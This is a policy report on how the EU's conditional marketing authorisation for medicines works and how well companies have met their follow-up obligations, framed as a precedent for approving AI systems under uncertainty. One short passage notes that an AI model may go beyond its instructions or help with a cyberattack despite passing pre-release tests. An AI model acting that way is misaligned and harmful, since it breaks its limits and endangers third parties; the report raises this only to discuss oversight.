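# Conditional marketing authorisation and accelerated pathways at the European Medicines Agency as precedents for approving AI under uncertainty

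## How the EU approves medicines, and why AI raises the same problem

A company needs a marketing authorisation to sell a medicine in the European Union. To get one, it must ordinarily show with complete clinical data that the medicine works and that its risks are acceptable. The EU can also grant a conditional marketing authorisation based on less complete clinical data. This authorisation lasts one year at a time, and the company must deliver the missing evidence by stated dates. EU law calls these duties "specific obligations".

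The scheme dates from the mid-2000s, so there are two decades of decisions in which a public authority let products onto the market early and asked for the rest of the evidence afterwards. Developers of advanced AI systems also release their products while important questions about them remain open. Anyone who wants governments to require approval for such systems has to decide how much evidence to demand, and when. The European record with medicines is one place to see what happens when a regulator requires some of the evidence before approval and the rest later.

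### Who decides

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates the scientific evidence on a medicine, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, makes the legal decision on whether to authorise it. One authorisation covers the whole EU. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004) is the legal basis for this route, called the centralised procedure. The procedure is compulsory for some medicines, and the Commission's *Authorisation procedures* lists biotechnology products, medicines for rare diseases, and medicines with a new active substance against AIDS, cancer, neurodegenerative disorders or diabetes.

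The company runs the trials and submits the results to the EMA's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP), a body of experts nominated by the member states. The EMA describes the assessment in *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*. Two CHMP members, the rapporteur and co-rapporteur, lead teams that separately assess the evidence and write reports, which other members then review. Inspectors may visit the factory or a trial site. By day 120 the committee agrees a list of questions for the company and stops the clock, usually for three months, while the company prepares its answers. By day 180 there is usually a second, shorter round of questions, with a pause of about a month. If major objections remain, the company can argue its case before the committee in person. The CHMP must adopt its opinion by day 210. The pauses don't count towards that limit, so the whole assessment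 usually takes about a year.

The committee reaches most opinions by consensus. When members cannot agree, the majority view prevails, and the EMA publishes the dissents with the dissenters' names. A company that receives a refusal has 15 days to ask for a re-examination. Two new rapporteurs then review the disputed points, but the company may not submit new evidence.

The CHMP's opinion is a recommendation. The Commission uses it to draft a decision, lets the member states comment, and should adopt the final decision within 67 days of the opinion, according to the European Commission.

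At the same time, a second EMA committee, which deals with drug safety, reviews the company's plan for managing risks after the medicine goes on sale. The plan covers the known risks and how the company will learn about unknown ones. Even a standard authorisation leaves some questions open, because trials include a limited number of patients for a limited time. A side effect that affects one person in 20,000 will probably not appear in a trial of 600. A standard authorisation does not depend on outstanding specific obligations, but it can still require the company to carry out further studies.

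The EU published a reform of its pharmaceutical law on 3 December 2026 that will cut the assessment from 210 days to 180. The reform enters into force on 23 December, but most of it applies only from December 2028 (Europa Press, *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica*, 2026). It also reduces the EMA's five scientific committees for human medicines to two, one of which is the CHMP. A new regulation replaces the one from 2004 (Loyens & Loeff, *EU Pharma Package Approved*, 2026). The company, the CHMP and the Commission keep their current roles.

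### What counts as evidence

An invented drug, Exemplib, helps to explain the vocabulary. It treats a fast-growing cancer that has no other good treatment.

The CHMP has to judge Exemplib's benefit-risk balance, which means deciding whether its benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use. Suppose that Exemplib causes severe liver damage in one patient in twenty. That risk may be acceptable for people who otherwise have a year to live, but it almost certainly is not for people with a slow-growing tumour that surgeons can remove. The same drug with the same data can therefore have a positive balance in one use and a negative balance in another. No formula determines when the balance is positive, so the committee members weigh the evidence and may disagree.

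The best evidence of benefit comes from a randomised trial. The company recruits, say, 600 patients and randomly assigns each to receive either Exemplib plus the usual care or the usual care alone. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be similar in everything else, such as age, fitness and how far the cancer has spread. If the Exemplib group then lives for 15 months on average and the other group for 11, and the gap is too large to be luck, the drug is the likely reason. The drawback is that the trial is slow, because the company has to find the patients and then follow them until enough have died for a reliable comparison. Suppose this takes three years from the day of the application.

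A single-arm trial is quicker. Every participant gets the medicine, and there is no comparison group. The company gives Exemplib to 100 patients, and within six months the tumours of 40 of them have shrunk substantially. This is good evidence that the drug shrinks tumours, because tumours of this kind seldom shrink on their own. The company also reports that the 100 patients lived for 15 months on average, against 11 months in old hospital records. This is much weaker evidence that the drug extends life, because patients well enough to join a trial might have lived longer anyway, and without a comparison group nobody can tell whether they would have.

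Tumour shrinkage in this example is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for what matters to patients. Patients care about living longer or feeling better. Doctors can measure shrinkage within months, whereas survival takes years, and so shrinkage is tempting as a substitute. It is a good substitute only if drugs that shrink this tumour also lengthen life. The link can break in several ways. The tumour may shrink and then grow back faster, or the cells that survive may be the dangerous ones, or the liver damage may kill about as many people as the drug saves. (A surrogate endpoint and a single-arm trial are separate weaknesses. A company can run a randomised trial that measures only shrinkage, and it will then know reliably that Exemplib shrinks tumours and still not know whether anyone lives longer.)

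A confirmatory study tests whether the benefit a regulator presumed when granting early approval is real. For Exemplib, this would be the randomised trial of 600 patients with survival as the outcome.

### The dilemma

Suppose the company applies when it has the results of the 100-patient trial but is only just starting the randomised trial. Each year 2,000 people in the EU develop this cancer, so about 6,000 will develop it before the survival results arrive.

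If Exemplib lengthens life, waiting for the trial results denies it to nearly all of those 6,000 people, many of whom will die before it goes on sale. Approving it now exposes up to 6,000 people to a toxic drug that may do nothing for them. At a rate of one in twenty, up to 300 would suffer severe liver damage, and some patients will have passed up other care to take the drug. The CHMP cannot tell at the time of the application whether Exemplib lengthens life. Only the trial can settle that, and it will take three years. Refusing to decide has the same effect on patients as deciding to wait.

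How people weigh the two errors depends on how serious the illness is. EUPATI, a body that teaches patients about medicines development, notes in *Non-standard marketing authorisations* that patients and those who treat them will accept greater risks, especially unknown ones, when a disease is disabling or deadly. Dying patients still have something to lose, however, since someone with eleven months left can lose several of them to side effects.

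The EU's rules on conditional authorisation open with recitals, available on EUR-Lex, that explain the binding text. These cover both the benefit of easier access for patients with unmet needs and the danger of authorising medicines whose risks outweigh their benefits. The rules balance the two through specific obligations, which require a company that receives a conditional authorisation to complete or begin studies that test whether the benefit-risk balance is in fact positive.

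Under conditional authorisation, the regulator provisionally approves a drug on limited evidence and reviews the decision when better evidence arrives. In principle this eases the dilemma considerably, since patients get the drug early and a useless drug stays on the market for only a few years. But it assumes that the company will finish the study, which may become harder once Exemplib is on sale, because patients who can get the drug from a doctor have little reason to enter a trial where they have a 50% chance of not getting it. It also assumes that, if the result is bad, the authority will be willing to withdraw a medicine people are already using. We can only tell whether these assumptions hold by looking at the scheme's record.

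### Four routes to the market

Conditional authorisation is one of four routes that differ in what they relax.

| Route | What it relaxes | Are complete data expected? | How long the authorisation lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard authorisation | Nothing | Yes, before approval | Five years, then normally without limit |
| Conditional authorisation | When the complete clinical data must arrive | Yes, after approval, by agreed dates | One year, renewable |
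| Authorisation under exceptional circumstances | Whether the complete data must arrive at all | No, normally never | Five years, renewable, with a review every year |
| Accelerated assessment | The EMA's working time: at most 150 days instead of 210 | Depends on the type of authorisation; the evidence standard does not change | Depends on the type of authorisation |

The second and third rows are easy to confuse, because in both cases the company sells a medicine on incomplete data and must do further work for the regulator. They differ in whether the regulator expects to get the full data eventually. A conditional authorisation is for a company that can probably produce the full data within a foreseeable time, and it has other criteria, including an unmet medical need. Exemplib would be a candidate, since its randomised trial is under way. But if Exemplib's cancer struck only 30 people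 a year in the whole EU, no company could recruit 600 of them for a trial, and we might never learn whether the drug lengthens life. Authorisation under exceptional circumstances exists for such cases. According to EUPATI, it can also be granted when the present state of science doesn't allow anyone to obtain the information, or when collecting it would be unethical.

Accelerated assessment is a faster timetable rather than a type of authorisation, so a company can combine it with a standard, conditional or exceptional authorisation. The experts review the same file against the same standard in fewer days. The term is easily confused with "accelerated approval" in the United States, which means approval on a surrogate endpoint with confirmatory studies to follow and is much closer to the EU's conditional authorisation.

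The conditional route is a small part of the EMA's work. According to EMA's *Human Medicines in 2025* (2026), the CHMP adopted 104 positive opinions and 7 negative ones in 2025, and companies withdrew 22 applications. Of the 104 positive opinions, 8 were for conditional authorisations and 2 for authorisations under exceptional circumstances, which leaves 94 for the standard route. Three medicines, all on the standard route, went through accelerated assessment.

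Eight in 104 is about one in thirteen, but this understates how often new medicines take this route. The 104 include 41 biosimilars and 10 generics, which are versions of medicines already in use and so raise few questions about whether the treatment works. Without them, the share is 8 in 53, or roughly one in seven. Six of the eight are cancer treatments. The other two are Rezdiffra, for a liver disease, and Duvyzat, for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. In *Key achievements in 2025*, the EMA says such medicines are approved early because the benefit of earlier access outweighs the potential risks of limited data.

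A medicine is not approved just because it treats a grave disease. In the same year, the CHMP gave a negative opinion on Elevidys, another treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The committee issues a negative opinion when it cannot agree that a medicine's benefit-risk balance is positive. Every route requires a positive balance, but the conditional route lets the committee judge it on less clinical data.

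### The same problem in AI

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. The same model may write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The company that develops the model tests it before release and decides whether the results are good enough. The tests might measure how much help the model gives to someone planning a cyberattack, or how often it goes beyond its instructions. But testers can try only a small sample of what millions of users will ask for, and a model that doesn't do something dangerous in a test may still do it for a user who finds a better way of asking. A good test score is therefore like a surrogate endpoint, in that it stands in for safe behaviour in use, and how well it predicts that behaviour is often uncertain. This gives the developer a choice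 much like the CHMP's with Exemplib. Holding the model back denies people a useful product, while releasing it exposes them to harms that the tests may have missed. One difference is that the side effects of Exemplib fall on patients who agreed to take it, whereas a cyberattack carried out with a model's help can hit people who have never used the model.

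## The rules of conditional marketing authorisation

The legal power to grant a conditional marketing authorisation comes from Article 14(7) of Regulation 726/2004, in the original numbering. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006) sets out the detailed rules, and the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the scientific application and the practical arrangements* (2016) is the main document on how the CHMP applies them. These rules apply at least until December 2028, when most of the EU's new pharmaceutical law takes effect.

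### Which medicines qualify

The medicine must be one that can go through the centralised procedure, and it must belong to at least one of three groups:

- medicines that treat, prevent or diagnose a seriously debilitating or life-threatening disease
- medicines for emergencies, in response to a public health threat that the World Health Organization or the EU has formally recognised
- medicines that the EU has designated as "orphan" medicines, which are medicines for rare diseases

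A company that relies on the seriousness of the disease has to support the claim with figures. For a life-threatening disease this is fairly easy, because death rates and life expectancy are usually known. For a seriously debilitating disease, the European Medicines Agency asks for evidence of a well-established major impact on patients' day-to-day lives. Death or serious disability must also affect an important share of the people who would take the medicine. Exemplib, the invented cancer drug, would qualify easily, but a drug for a skin condition that is a nuisance to nearly all patients and kills one in 50,000 presumably would not.

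The company normally asks for a conditional authorisation when it applies. The CHMP can also propose one during the assessment, usually in its day-120 list of questions. This gives the committee an option besides granting or refusing a standard authorisation when the clinical data are promising but too limited to support one. The company must say whether it agrees and, if it does, show that its medicine meets the requirements for conditional authorisation.

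Before they apply, companies can also ask the EMA whether their medicine belongs to one of the three groups and would meet an unmet medical need. The European Commission provided for this advice because companies plan their trials early, and the right plan depends heavily on whether a conditional authorisation is possible.

### The four tests

A medicine that qualifies must then pass four tests, set out in Article 4 of the 2006 regulation. A medicine that fails any of them receives a negative opinion unless it meets the requirements for a standard authorisation.

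The benefit-risk balance must be positive, as on every other route, but the regulation allows the clinical data, meaning the data from studies in people, to be incomplete. The company must still supply complete data from laboratory and animal studies and on the medicine's manufacture and quality. The committee may also accept gaps in these data, but only in a recognised emergency.

The European Medicines Agency gives examples of clinical data that a company can supply after authorisation. One is survival data for a cancer drug. Another is data on how many infections a vaccine prevents, when the company so far has results only on the immune response. In other cases the company may have measured the right outcome in too few patients or for too short a time, or it may have little information on people who take the drug with other medicines.

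When the early evidence rests on a surrogate endpoint, the company must explain how reliable the endpoint is and why the remaining doubt is acceptable. The endpoint has to be reasonably likely to translate into a real benefit. If researchers have already fully validated it as a substitute for that benefit, and no further data on the benefit itself are needed, a standard authorisation may be appropriate instead.

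The committee has to weigh the benefits against both the risks found in the trials and the risk that comes from the missing data. Nobody can estimate that second risk precisely, so the EMA expects the early results to point to a compelling benefit. If Exemplib shrinks the tumours of 40 patients in 100, its benefit could turn out much smaller than it looks and still outweigh the liver damage. If it had shrunk the tumours of only 8, even a small overestimate of the benefit could mean that the liver damage outweighed it.

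Even so, a "positive" balance is less certain here than in a standard authorisation. The regulation does not specify how confident the committee must be, so two members could both vote for Exemplib when one is nearly sure that it extends life and the other thinks this only somewhat more likely than not. The regulation describes the follow-up studies as confirming that the balance is positive, which would be unnecessary if the committee already knew.

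The second requirement is that the company will probably be able to supply the complete data. The EMA asks for a description of each planned study, including its design, number of patients, comparison group, main measurements and important dates. It also asks for a critical discussion of whether the study is feasible, including the risk that approval will slow recruitment. In a blinded trial, approval may also mean that patients and doctors have to be told who is getting the drug, which can bias the results.

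The answer for Exemplib depends a lot on how far its randomised trial has got. If 550 of the 600 patients have joined when the drug goes on sale, recruitment is no longer much of a worry. If the company has not enrolled anyone, the committee must predict whether enough patients will still join. If the committee cannot expect the studies to finish in reasonable time, it may give a negative opinion for that reason alone. The EMA strongly encourages companies to discuss the whole plan with it before applying, including what would follow from each possible result.

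The medicine must also meet an unmet medical need. Under the regulation, such a need exists when the EU has authorised no satisfactory way to diagnose, prevent or treat the condition. It also exists when there is a satisfactory treatment, if the new medicine brings a "major therapeutic advantage". Normally that means a meaningful improvement in efficacy or safety. In exceptional cases, a major improvement in care is enough, such as allowing patients who previously had to stay in hospital to be treated at home.

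The EMA normally expects a company that claims an advantage over an existing treatment to prove it with randomised trials. A company with only a single-arm trial therefore has a much easier case to make when patients have no satisfactory alternative.

A medicine with a conditional authorisation does not count as having met the need, because its full benefit is still unconfirmed. If Exemplib has a conditional authorisation, a rival company can still apply for one for the same cancer. It has to show that its drug can be expected to meet the need at least as well as Exemplib seems to, and the exclusive rights granted to orphan medicines may still block a similar drug. This is fair to the rival and gives patients a second option in case Exemplib fails. But several drugs whose full benefit is unconfirmed can then be on sale for one disease, and their makers may be competing for the same patients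 for their confirmatory studies.

Finally, the benefit to public health of having the medicine available immediately must outweigh the risk from the missing data. This requirement differs from the benefit-risk balance because it compares approving the medicine now with approving it when the complete data should be ready. For Exemplib, waiting would delay approval by three years and affect about 6,000 patients. If the trial were going to report in four months, the delay would affect fewer than 700 patients, and the committee might reasonably decide to wait even if it thought the drug's benefit-risk balance was positive.

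The EMA wants companies to quantify, as far as they can, both the benefit of early access and the risk from missing data. The benefit is easier to quantify, since it depends largely on how many people have the disease and what happens to them without treatment. Calculating the risk would require the data that are missing.

### What the company owes after approval

The specific obligations can cover studies already under way as well as new ones, and the Commission can also require the company to collect further safety data. The EMA wants each obligation to address an identified question about the medicine, and the company has to explain how the study will answer it. Randomised trials are typical, though other studies can count. Some supporting evidence may come from a related use of the medicine, such as treating an earlier stage of the same cancer. Patients at that stage may be easier to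 recruit, but their results are less informative about the people already taking the drug.

The conditional authorisation must state the company's obligations and the deadlines for meeting them, and the EMA must publish both. The published deadlines let outsiders distinguish a late study from one that is simply taking a long time.

The company must also tell doctors and patients that the authorisation is conditional. This notice appears in the summary of product characteristics, the official description of the medicine for health professionals, and in the package leaflet. The summary also gives the date when the authorisation is due for renewal. The company sends the authorities a safety report at least every six months, and immediately if they ask for one.

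The European Medicines Agency accepts a change to a due date only when the company justifies it and nobody could have expected the reason at the time of authorisation. For an extension, the interim evidence must also indicate that the benefit of keeping the medicine on sale still outweighs the risk from the missing data. A company that expects a delay must report it promptly and explain how it affects the benefit-risk balance.

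These conditions are strict as written but hard to apply to individual cases. Suppose Exemplib's trial recruits slowly because patients would rather get the drug from their doctors than enrol. The EMA warns companies about this before approval, so the company can hardly call the delay unexpected. But refusing an extension will not bring in more patients, and the committee still needs the trial's result.

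### The yearly renewal

The holder must apply for renewal at least six months before the authorisation expires. If the Commission authorises Exemplib on 1 March 2027, the authorisation lasts until the end of February 2028, and the company must apply by the end of August 2027. The CHMP then has 90 days, until the end of November, to give its opinion. The EMA plans for 60 days and uses the other 30 only if the committee has further questions.

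The first application therefore arrives when the drug has been on sale for only six months. It will rarely contain new results on survival. What it can show is whether the study is on course. With the application, the company submits an interim report on its specific obligations. For a clinical trial, the EMA recommends that the report cover:

- how many patients have joined, over time and at each hospital
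- how many have dropped out, and how much data is missing
- the side effects seen so far
- any important departures from the trial's plan
- whether the original assumptions still hold, for example about how many patients would die during the trial
- any expected delay

The company does not have to reveal early results that the trial's own rules keep confidential.

A report of this kind can show a problem long before the due date. If Exemplib's company planned to recruit 600 patients in two years and has 90 after the first year, recruitment at that rate would take more than six years. The committee can see this at the renewal and ask for more hospitals, a different study or a new date.

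At each renewal, the CHMP considers whether the benefit-risk balance is still positive and whether the obligations or their dates should change. It also advises the Commission whether to maintain, vary, suspend or revoke the authorisation.

A conditional marketing authorisation expires after a year, and a holder that does not apply to renew it loses it. If the holder applies on time, the authorisation stays valid until the European Commission makes a decision, even if that happens after the year is over. The Commission explains in the recitals that a medicine should leave the market only for reasons of public health. This rule protects patients from losing their treatment because an official is slow, but it also means that the medicine stays on sale by default and that removing it takes a decision, as it would for a medicine with a standard authorisation.

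### Conversion to a standard authorisation

Once the company has fulfilled its specific obligations, the CHMP may recommend a standard authorisation. It can do this when it assesses the last of the required data, without waiting for the next renewal.

If Exemplib's trial finishes on time but patients taking the drug live no longer than the others, the company has met its obligation to deliver the study. But the trial has failed to confirm the benefit on which the committee relied, so the committee has to reconsider the balance of benefits and risks. Conversion to a standard authorisation is not automatic even after a good result, because under the regulation the committee "may" recommend it.

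The regulation sets no maximum number of renewals. Its recitals say that an authorisation is not meant to remain conditional indefinitely, but the binding articles allow renewal every year. A medicine can therefore stay conditional for as long as the CHMP and the Commission keep renewing it. A fixed limit would put more pressure on companies to finish the required studies. It could also force the Commission to withdraw a useful drug because of bad luck in its trial, or to convert an authorisation to a standard one while the evidence was still incomplete.

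### Sanctions

The authorities can respond to bad results or missing data in several ways. A variation changes the terms of the authorisation, for instance by limiting the medicine to the patients for whom the evidence is strongest. A suspension temporarily stops sales, and a revocation cancels the authorisation. The Commission can also let the authorisation lapse by refusing to renew it.

A missed deadline doesn't automatically trigger any of these measures. According to the European Medicines Agency, when a holder does not comply with its specific obligations, the CHMP may consider the positive benefit-risk balance unconfirmed and recommend action. So when a company fails to comply, the committee has to decide whether it can still confirm that the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks.

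That works reasonably well when the missing evidence makes people doubt the medicine, but badly when the company is at fault and the medicine still looks good. Suppose Exemplib's trial is two years late because the company moved the money to another project. If the CHMP still believes that the drug extends life, revoking the authorisation to punish the company would hurt patients. If the Commission keeps renewing the authorisation, the company goes on selling the drug and faces no penalty for the delay.

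A fine would avoid this dilemma because it penalises the company without taking the drug away from patients. The 2006 regulation on conditional authorisation does not provide for fines, but a separate law, Regulation 658/2007, allows the Commission to impose them for breaches of certain obligations connected with centralised authorisations. The maximum fine is 5% of the holder's EU turnover in the preceding business year, or €100 million for a company with EU sales of €2 billion. If the breach continues, the Commission can also impose daily payments of up to 2.5% of the holder's average daily EU turnover, or about €137,000 a day for the same company.

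Such sums could easily exceed what a company saves by putting off a trial. Whether they change its behaviour depends on how likely it thinks a fine is. The Commission would have to show that the company breached an obligation, and a company that has agreed a later date with the CHMP can argue that it breached none. Each extension therefore makes a fine for the original delay harder to justify.

### What the 2026 reform changes

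The Commission proposed the reform of EU pharmaceutical law in April 2023. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a provisional agreement on 11 December 2025. The Council adopted its formal position on 28 September 2026. On 25 November, Parliament's president announced in plenary that the package counted as adopted, according to 24 Chasa's *ЕП затяга контрола върху доставките на лекарства* (2026).

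The compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision of medicinal products* (2026), dates from February. Lawyers and linguists then revised the wording. Mondaq's *EU Pharmaceutical Package* (2026) reports that the main elements of the compromise remained intact, and the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU Pharma Package* (2026) likewise describes the final texts as keeping the agreed framework.

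The February text changes several rules but keeps the basic scheme. The benefit-risk balance must still be positive, the company must be likely to supply complete data, and the benefit of immediate availability must outweigh the risk from the missing data.

| | Rules of 2006 | Compromise text of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal of a conditional authorisation | Every year | Every year for the first three years, then every two years |
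| What can be conditional | The authorisation of a medicine | The authorisation of a medicine, or a new use of a medicine that is already authorised |
| Advantage needed over an existing treatment | A "major therapeutic advantage" | A clinically meaningful improvement in efficacy, or in safety with comparable efficacy |
| Length of a standard authorisation | Five years, then normally without limit | Normally without limit from the start |

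Less frequent renewals will save work for companies and the EMA. The drawback is that the longer gap begins after three years, when many confirmatory studies should be finished or close to it. Exemplib's trial was supposed to take three years. If it is late, the committee will have the most reason to check on it at that point, but the company's next regular review will come after two years instead of one.

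Being able to approve a new use conditionally may be the larger change. Suppose Exemplib has a standard authorisation for its original cancer, and a small trial then shows that it also shrinks tumours of another kind. The Commission will be able to approve the second use conditionally while the first keeps its standard authorisation. Patients with the second cancer would get access earlier, and the company would have to carry out a confirmatory study, as it would for a new drug.

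A conditional use will probably be harder to end than a conditional authorisation. In the February text, the one-year limit applies to an initial conditional authorisation but not to a conditional use added later. The EMA will still review the specific obligations on the same schedule. But the medicine's underlying authorisation will normally have no end date, so the Commission would have to issue a decision to remove the failed use. Doctors may also find it confusing to prescribe a drug with confirmed evidence for one cancer and unconfirmed evidence for another.

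The definition of unmet medical need moves into a new directive that accompanies the regulation. National Law Review's *The EU Pharma Package* (2026) describes the agreed definition as broader than the one the Commission proposed. The agreed definition covers life-threatening or severely debilitating diseases for which the EU has authorised no treatment, or for which the new medicine brings the improvement shown in the table. A "clinically meaningful" improvement sounds easier to achieve than a "major" advantage, but much will depend on how the EMA applies the phrase.

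The reform will also let the CHMP recommend requiring a company to substantiate a medicine's benefit after approval when there is substantial doubt whether a surrogate endpoint predicts the expected health outcome. The February text lists this obligation among the conditions that can accompany marketing authorisations in general, and the Commission is to set a deadline where necessary. A company with a standard authorisation could therefore have to run a study much like a conditional holder's, but without renewing its authorisation every year. This might improve the evidence on medicines that would have received a standard authorisation anyway, but it would be a step backwards if the committee used it for medicines that now receive a conditional one.

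If the CHMP finds within the first 90 days that the data are not good or mature enough to assess, it can set the company a deadline to fix the problem and end the assessment if the company misses it. This may discourage companies from applying too early. An authorisation holder that decides not to apply for renewal must give the EMA detailed reasons, declaring, for example, whether the medicine is harmful or ineffective or whether the decision is commercial. This should make it harder for a company to let a failed medicine's authorisation lapse without disclosing the failure.

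For emergencies, the reform keeps the conditional route and adds a separate temporary authorisation. The Commission may adopt further rules on the procedures for granting and renewing a conditional authorisation and for adding a conditional use. It may also decide which categories of medicine are eligible, so the three groups in the 2006 regulation could change again.

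## Whether companies delivered the promised evidence

Critics of conditional authorisation say that companies often deliver the promised evidence late, and that some of it is too weak to show whether the medicine helps patients. The EMA considers companies' compliance acceptable. Both sides use much the same public documents, and they disagree partly because they count different things.

### The first ten years

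The European Medicines Agency's *Conditional marketing authorisation* (2017) covers July 2006 to June 2016. In those ten years the European Commission granted 30 conditional authorisations, 17 of them for cancer medicines. It converted 11 to standard authorisations. Companies withdrew two for commercial reasons, both for pandemic flu vaccines. The remaining 17 were still conditional when the period ended, and the Commission had not revoked or suspended any.

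The 11 conversions took about four years on average. Sutent, a drug for kidney cancer and a rare gut tumour, took six months because its randomised trial was already running when the Commission authorised the drug. Vectibix, a bowel cancer drug, took just over seven years.

This average leaves out the medicines that had not yet converted, including Caprelsa, a thyroid cancer drug conditionally authorised in 2012, which turned out to be the slowest of all. In *Marketing authorisations for unmet medical needs*, Manellari, Musazzi and colleagues followed 71 conditional authorisations, excluding vaccines, up to November 2022. By then 33 had converted, after a mean of 4.0 years and a median of 3.0. Caprelsa took more than ten years. Every medicine in the sample dating from 2006 to 2013 did convert, so for those early medicines, at least, companies eventually supplied evidence that the CHMP accepted.

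The EMA also checked whether companies kept to their deadlines. Companies had completed 57 obligations by June 2016, and 40 of these (70%) had never needed a later due date. The EMA measured punctuality separately by comparing the day each result arrived with its due date, and 53 of the 57 (93%) were early or no more than a month late.

The due dates in that second comparison almost certainly include extensions the CHMP had already granted. Companies had received more than a year of extra time for seven of the 57 obligations, yet none of the 57 counts as more than a year late. The maker of Votrient, a kidney cancer drug, got 488 extra days for its main study because the study needed more patients, and the EMA counted the result as on time.

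### What the critics counted

Banzi and colleagues at the Mario Negri Institute in Italy found delays or discrepancies in more than a third of conditional approvals, according to *Comparison of the new Japanese legislation for expedited approval of regenerative medicine*. *Postauthorization Changes to Specific Obligations of Conditionally Authorized Medicines* (2019) records 39 changes to 27 of the 69 obligations for 26 medicines authorised between 2006 and 2016.

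The worst figure comes from *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* (Salcher-Konrad, Naci and Davis, 2020), which covers cancer drugs on which the EMA reached a decision between 2009 and 2013. As of December 2018, 61% of the follow-up obligations for the conditional authorisations were late.

| Source | Sample | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | 57 obligations completed by June 2016 | Obligations that needed a later due date | 30% |
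| European Medicines Agency | The same 57 | Results more than a month after the current due date | 7% |
| *Postauthorization Changes to Specific Obligations of Conditionally Authorized Medicines* | 69 obligations, medicines authorised 2006–2016 | Obligations with any change to the description or the due date | 39% |
| Salcher-Konrad and colleagues | Obligations for 10 conditionally authorised uses of cancer drugs, decided 2009–2013 | Results that came late, and unfinished studies behind schedule | 61% |

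All of these figures can be right. Suppose Exemplib's company owes three studies. It delivers two by the original dates and the third a year late, with the CHMP's agreement. Two of the three obligations (67%) needed no extension, and all three (100%) were met by the current due date. But anyone who counts medicines instead of obligations will record Exemplib as delayed.

In the EMA's own data, the deadline for the last piece of evidence had been postponed for 12 of the 28 medicines (43%) that still had an authorisation in 2016, which is consistent with what Banzi and colleagues found. The 2019 study's figure of 39% is higher than the EMA's 30% partly because it counts changes to what a study had to contain as well as changes to its date.

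Salcher-Konrad and colleagues' figure is also higher because they looked only at cancer drugs and included late studies that were still running, which a count of completed obligations leaves out. Of the ten conditionally authorised uses in their sample, one had met every obligation on time, four had met them all but with delays, and five still had late studies open. The median delay for these obligations was six months, much shorter than the 61% might lead a reader to expect.

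Companies miss their original deadlines fairly often, usually by months and occasionally by years. The original deadlines are the right measure of whether companies kept their promises, because an extension changes the promise.

### Why studies run late

Slow recruitment is the most common explanation for the long extensions in the EMA's report. The company behind Adcetris, a lymphoma drug, received five extra years for a study because the disease is rare and few patients fitted the study's criteria. Caprelsa's company received an extension almost as long. It had to compare patients with and without a certain tumour mutation, and it struggled to find enough who qualified.

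Some studies ran late because patients did better than expected. For example, if patients taking Exemplib live longer than the company assumed, its trial needs more time to record enough deaths. The company behind Tyverb, a breast cancer drug, had to measure how often the cancer spread to the brain, but it stopped its study because this happened too rarely. The CHMP accepted combined data from three other trials instead.

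The European Medicines Agency adds that the CHMP may set strict dates at the start and relax them only when a company gives a good reason. If so, some extensions are due to an ambitious timetable rather than to the company's negligence. This is plausible, but outsiders can rarely check it because, according to Manellari and colleagues, the authorities often postpone deadlines for no publicly apparent reason.

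The industry complains that the system is too rigid. In *Options to Improve the Application of the Conditional Marketing Authorisation System* (2015), EFPIA, the trade body for European drug companies, objected to the paperwork of the annual renewal and said that companies found it hard to adjust their obligations as the science changed. The record of the first decade gives the second complaint only limited support, since the CHMP agreed to later dates for 24 of 83 obligations and replaced whole studies when they proved unworkable.

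The EMA's main defence is that patients got these medicines about four years earlier than they would have through a standard authorisation. It calculates this figure as the time between the conditional authorisation and its conversion to a standard one, so the figure rises when companies take longer to deliver the evidence. If the company let Exemplib's trial drift from three years to six, patients would appear to have gained six years of early access instead of three. Patients do get access earlier, but this benefits them only if the medicine works.

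### Cancer medicines since 2017

The Commission now grants conditional authorisations much more often. Of the 89 it had granted by the end of 2023, 42 came in the last four years, according to *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines*. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*, by Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed account of the newer cases. It covers all 26 cancer medicines conditionally authorised from 2017 to 2022, with follow-up to 31 March 2025.

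These medicines reached the market on thin evidence, which made the follow-up evidence more important. All 28 main studies behind them used a surrogate endpoint as their main measure, and the median study measured the drug's effect in about 100 patients. Twenty-six of the 28 (92.9%) were single-arm trials, compared with only 15 of 29 main studies of cancer medicines in the EMA's first decade. One reason for the increase is that more of the newer drugs target rare cancers or cancers with a particular mutation, where companies may struggle to recruit enough patients for a randomised trial.

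By March 2025 the Commission had converted 10 of the 26 authorisations to standard ones, 2 had ended, and 14 were still conditional. The median time from authorisation to the final due date was 3.95 years. The median time from authorisation to conversion or ending, estimated by a method that accounts for the unresolved cases, was 4.46 years. The CHMP needs part of that roughly six-month gap to assess the results. So for the typical medicine, the original timetable accounted for most of the wait. Nine of the 26 had a final due date more than five years after authorisation. For larotrectinib, a drug for tumours with a rare genetic change, it was seven and a half years after.

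Missed deadlines are therefore a poor measure of how long patients and doctors wait for answers. A company with a seven-year deadline can meet it while doctors prescribe its drug for seven years without knowing whether it extends life. Spain's public health system agreed to pay for 22 of the 26 medicines, after a median of 2.38 years, so many companies could earn money there from a drug well before its status was settled.

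Of the 14 medicines that were still conditional in March 2025, ten had not reached their last due date and four had passed it, according to the table compiled by Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues.

| Medicine | Cancer | Last listed due date | Time since then, at 31 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trastuzumab deruxtecan | Breast | 1 March 2022 | 3 years and 1 month |
| Sotorasib | Lung | 31 March 2023 | 2 years |
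| Lorlatinib | Lung | 30 June 2024 | 9 months |
| Selpercatinib | Lung and thyroid | 28 February 2025 | 1 month |

These dates do not prove that any of the four companies breached an obligation. A company may have delivered its study on time, and the CHMP may still have been assessing it. The CHMP may have agreed to a later date that the table doesn't show. Or it may have received the study, found that it did not settle the question and asked for another. The CHMP did this with Vectibix in the first decade, adding an obligation after new data made it less certain about the drug.

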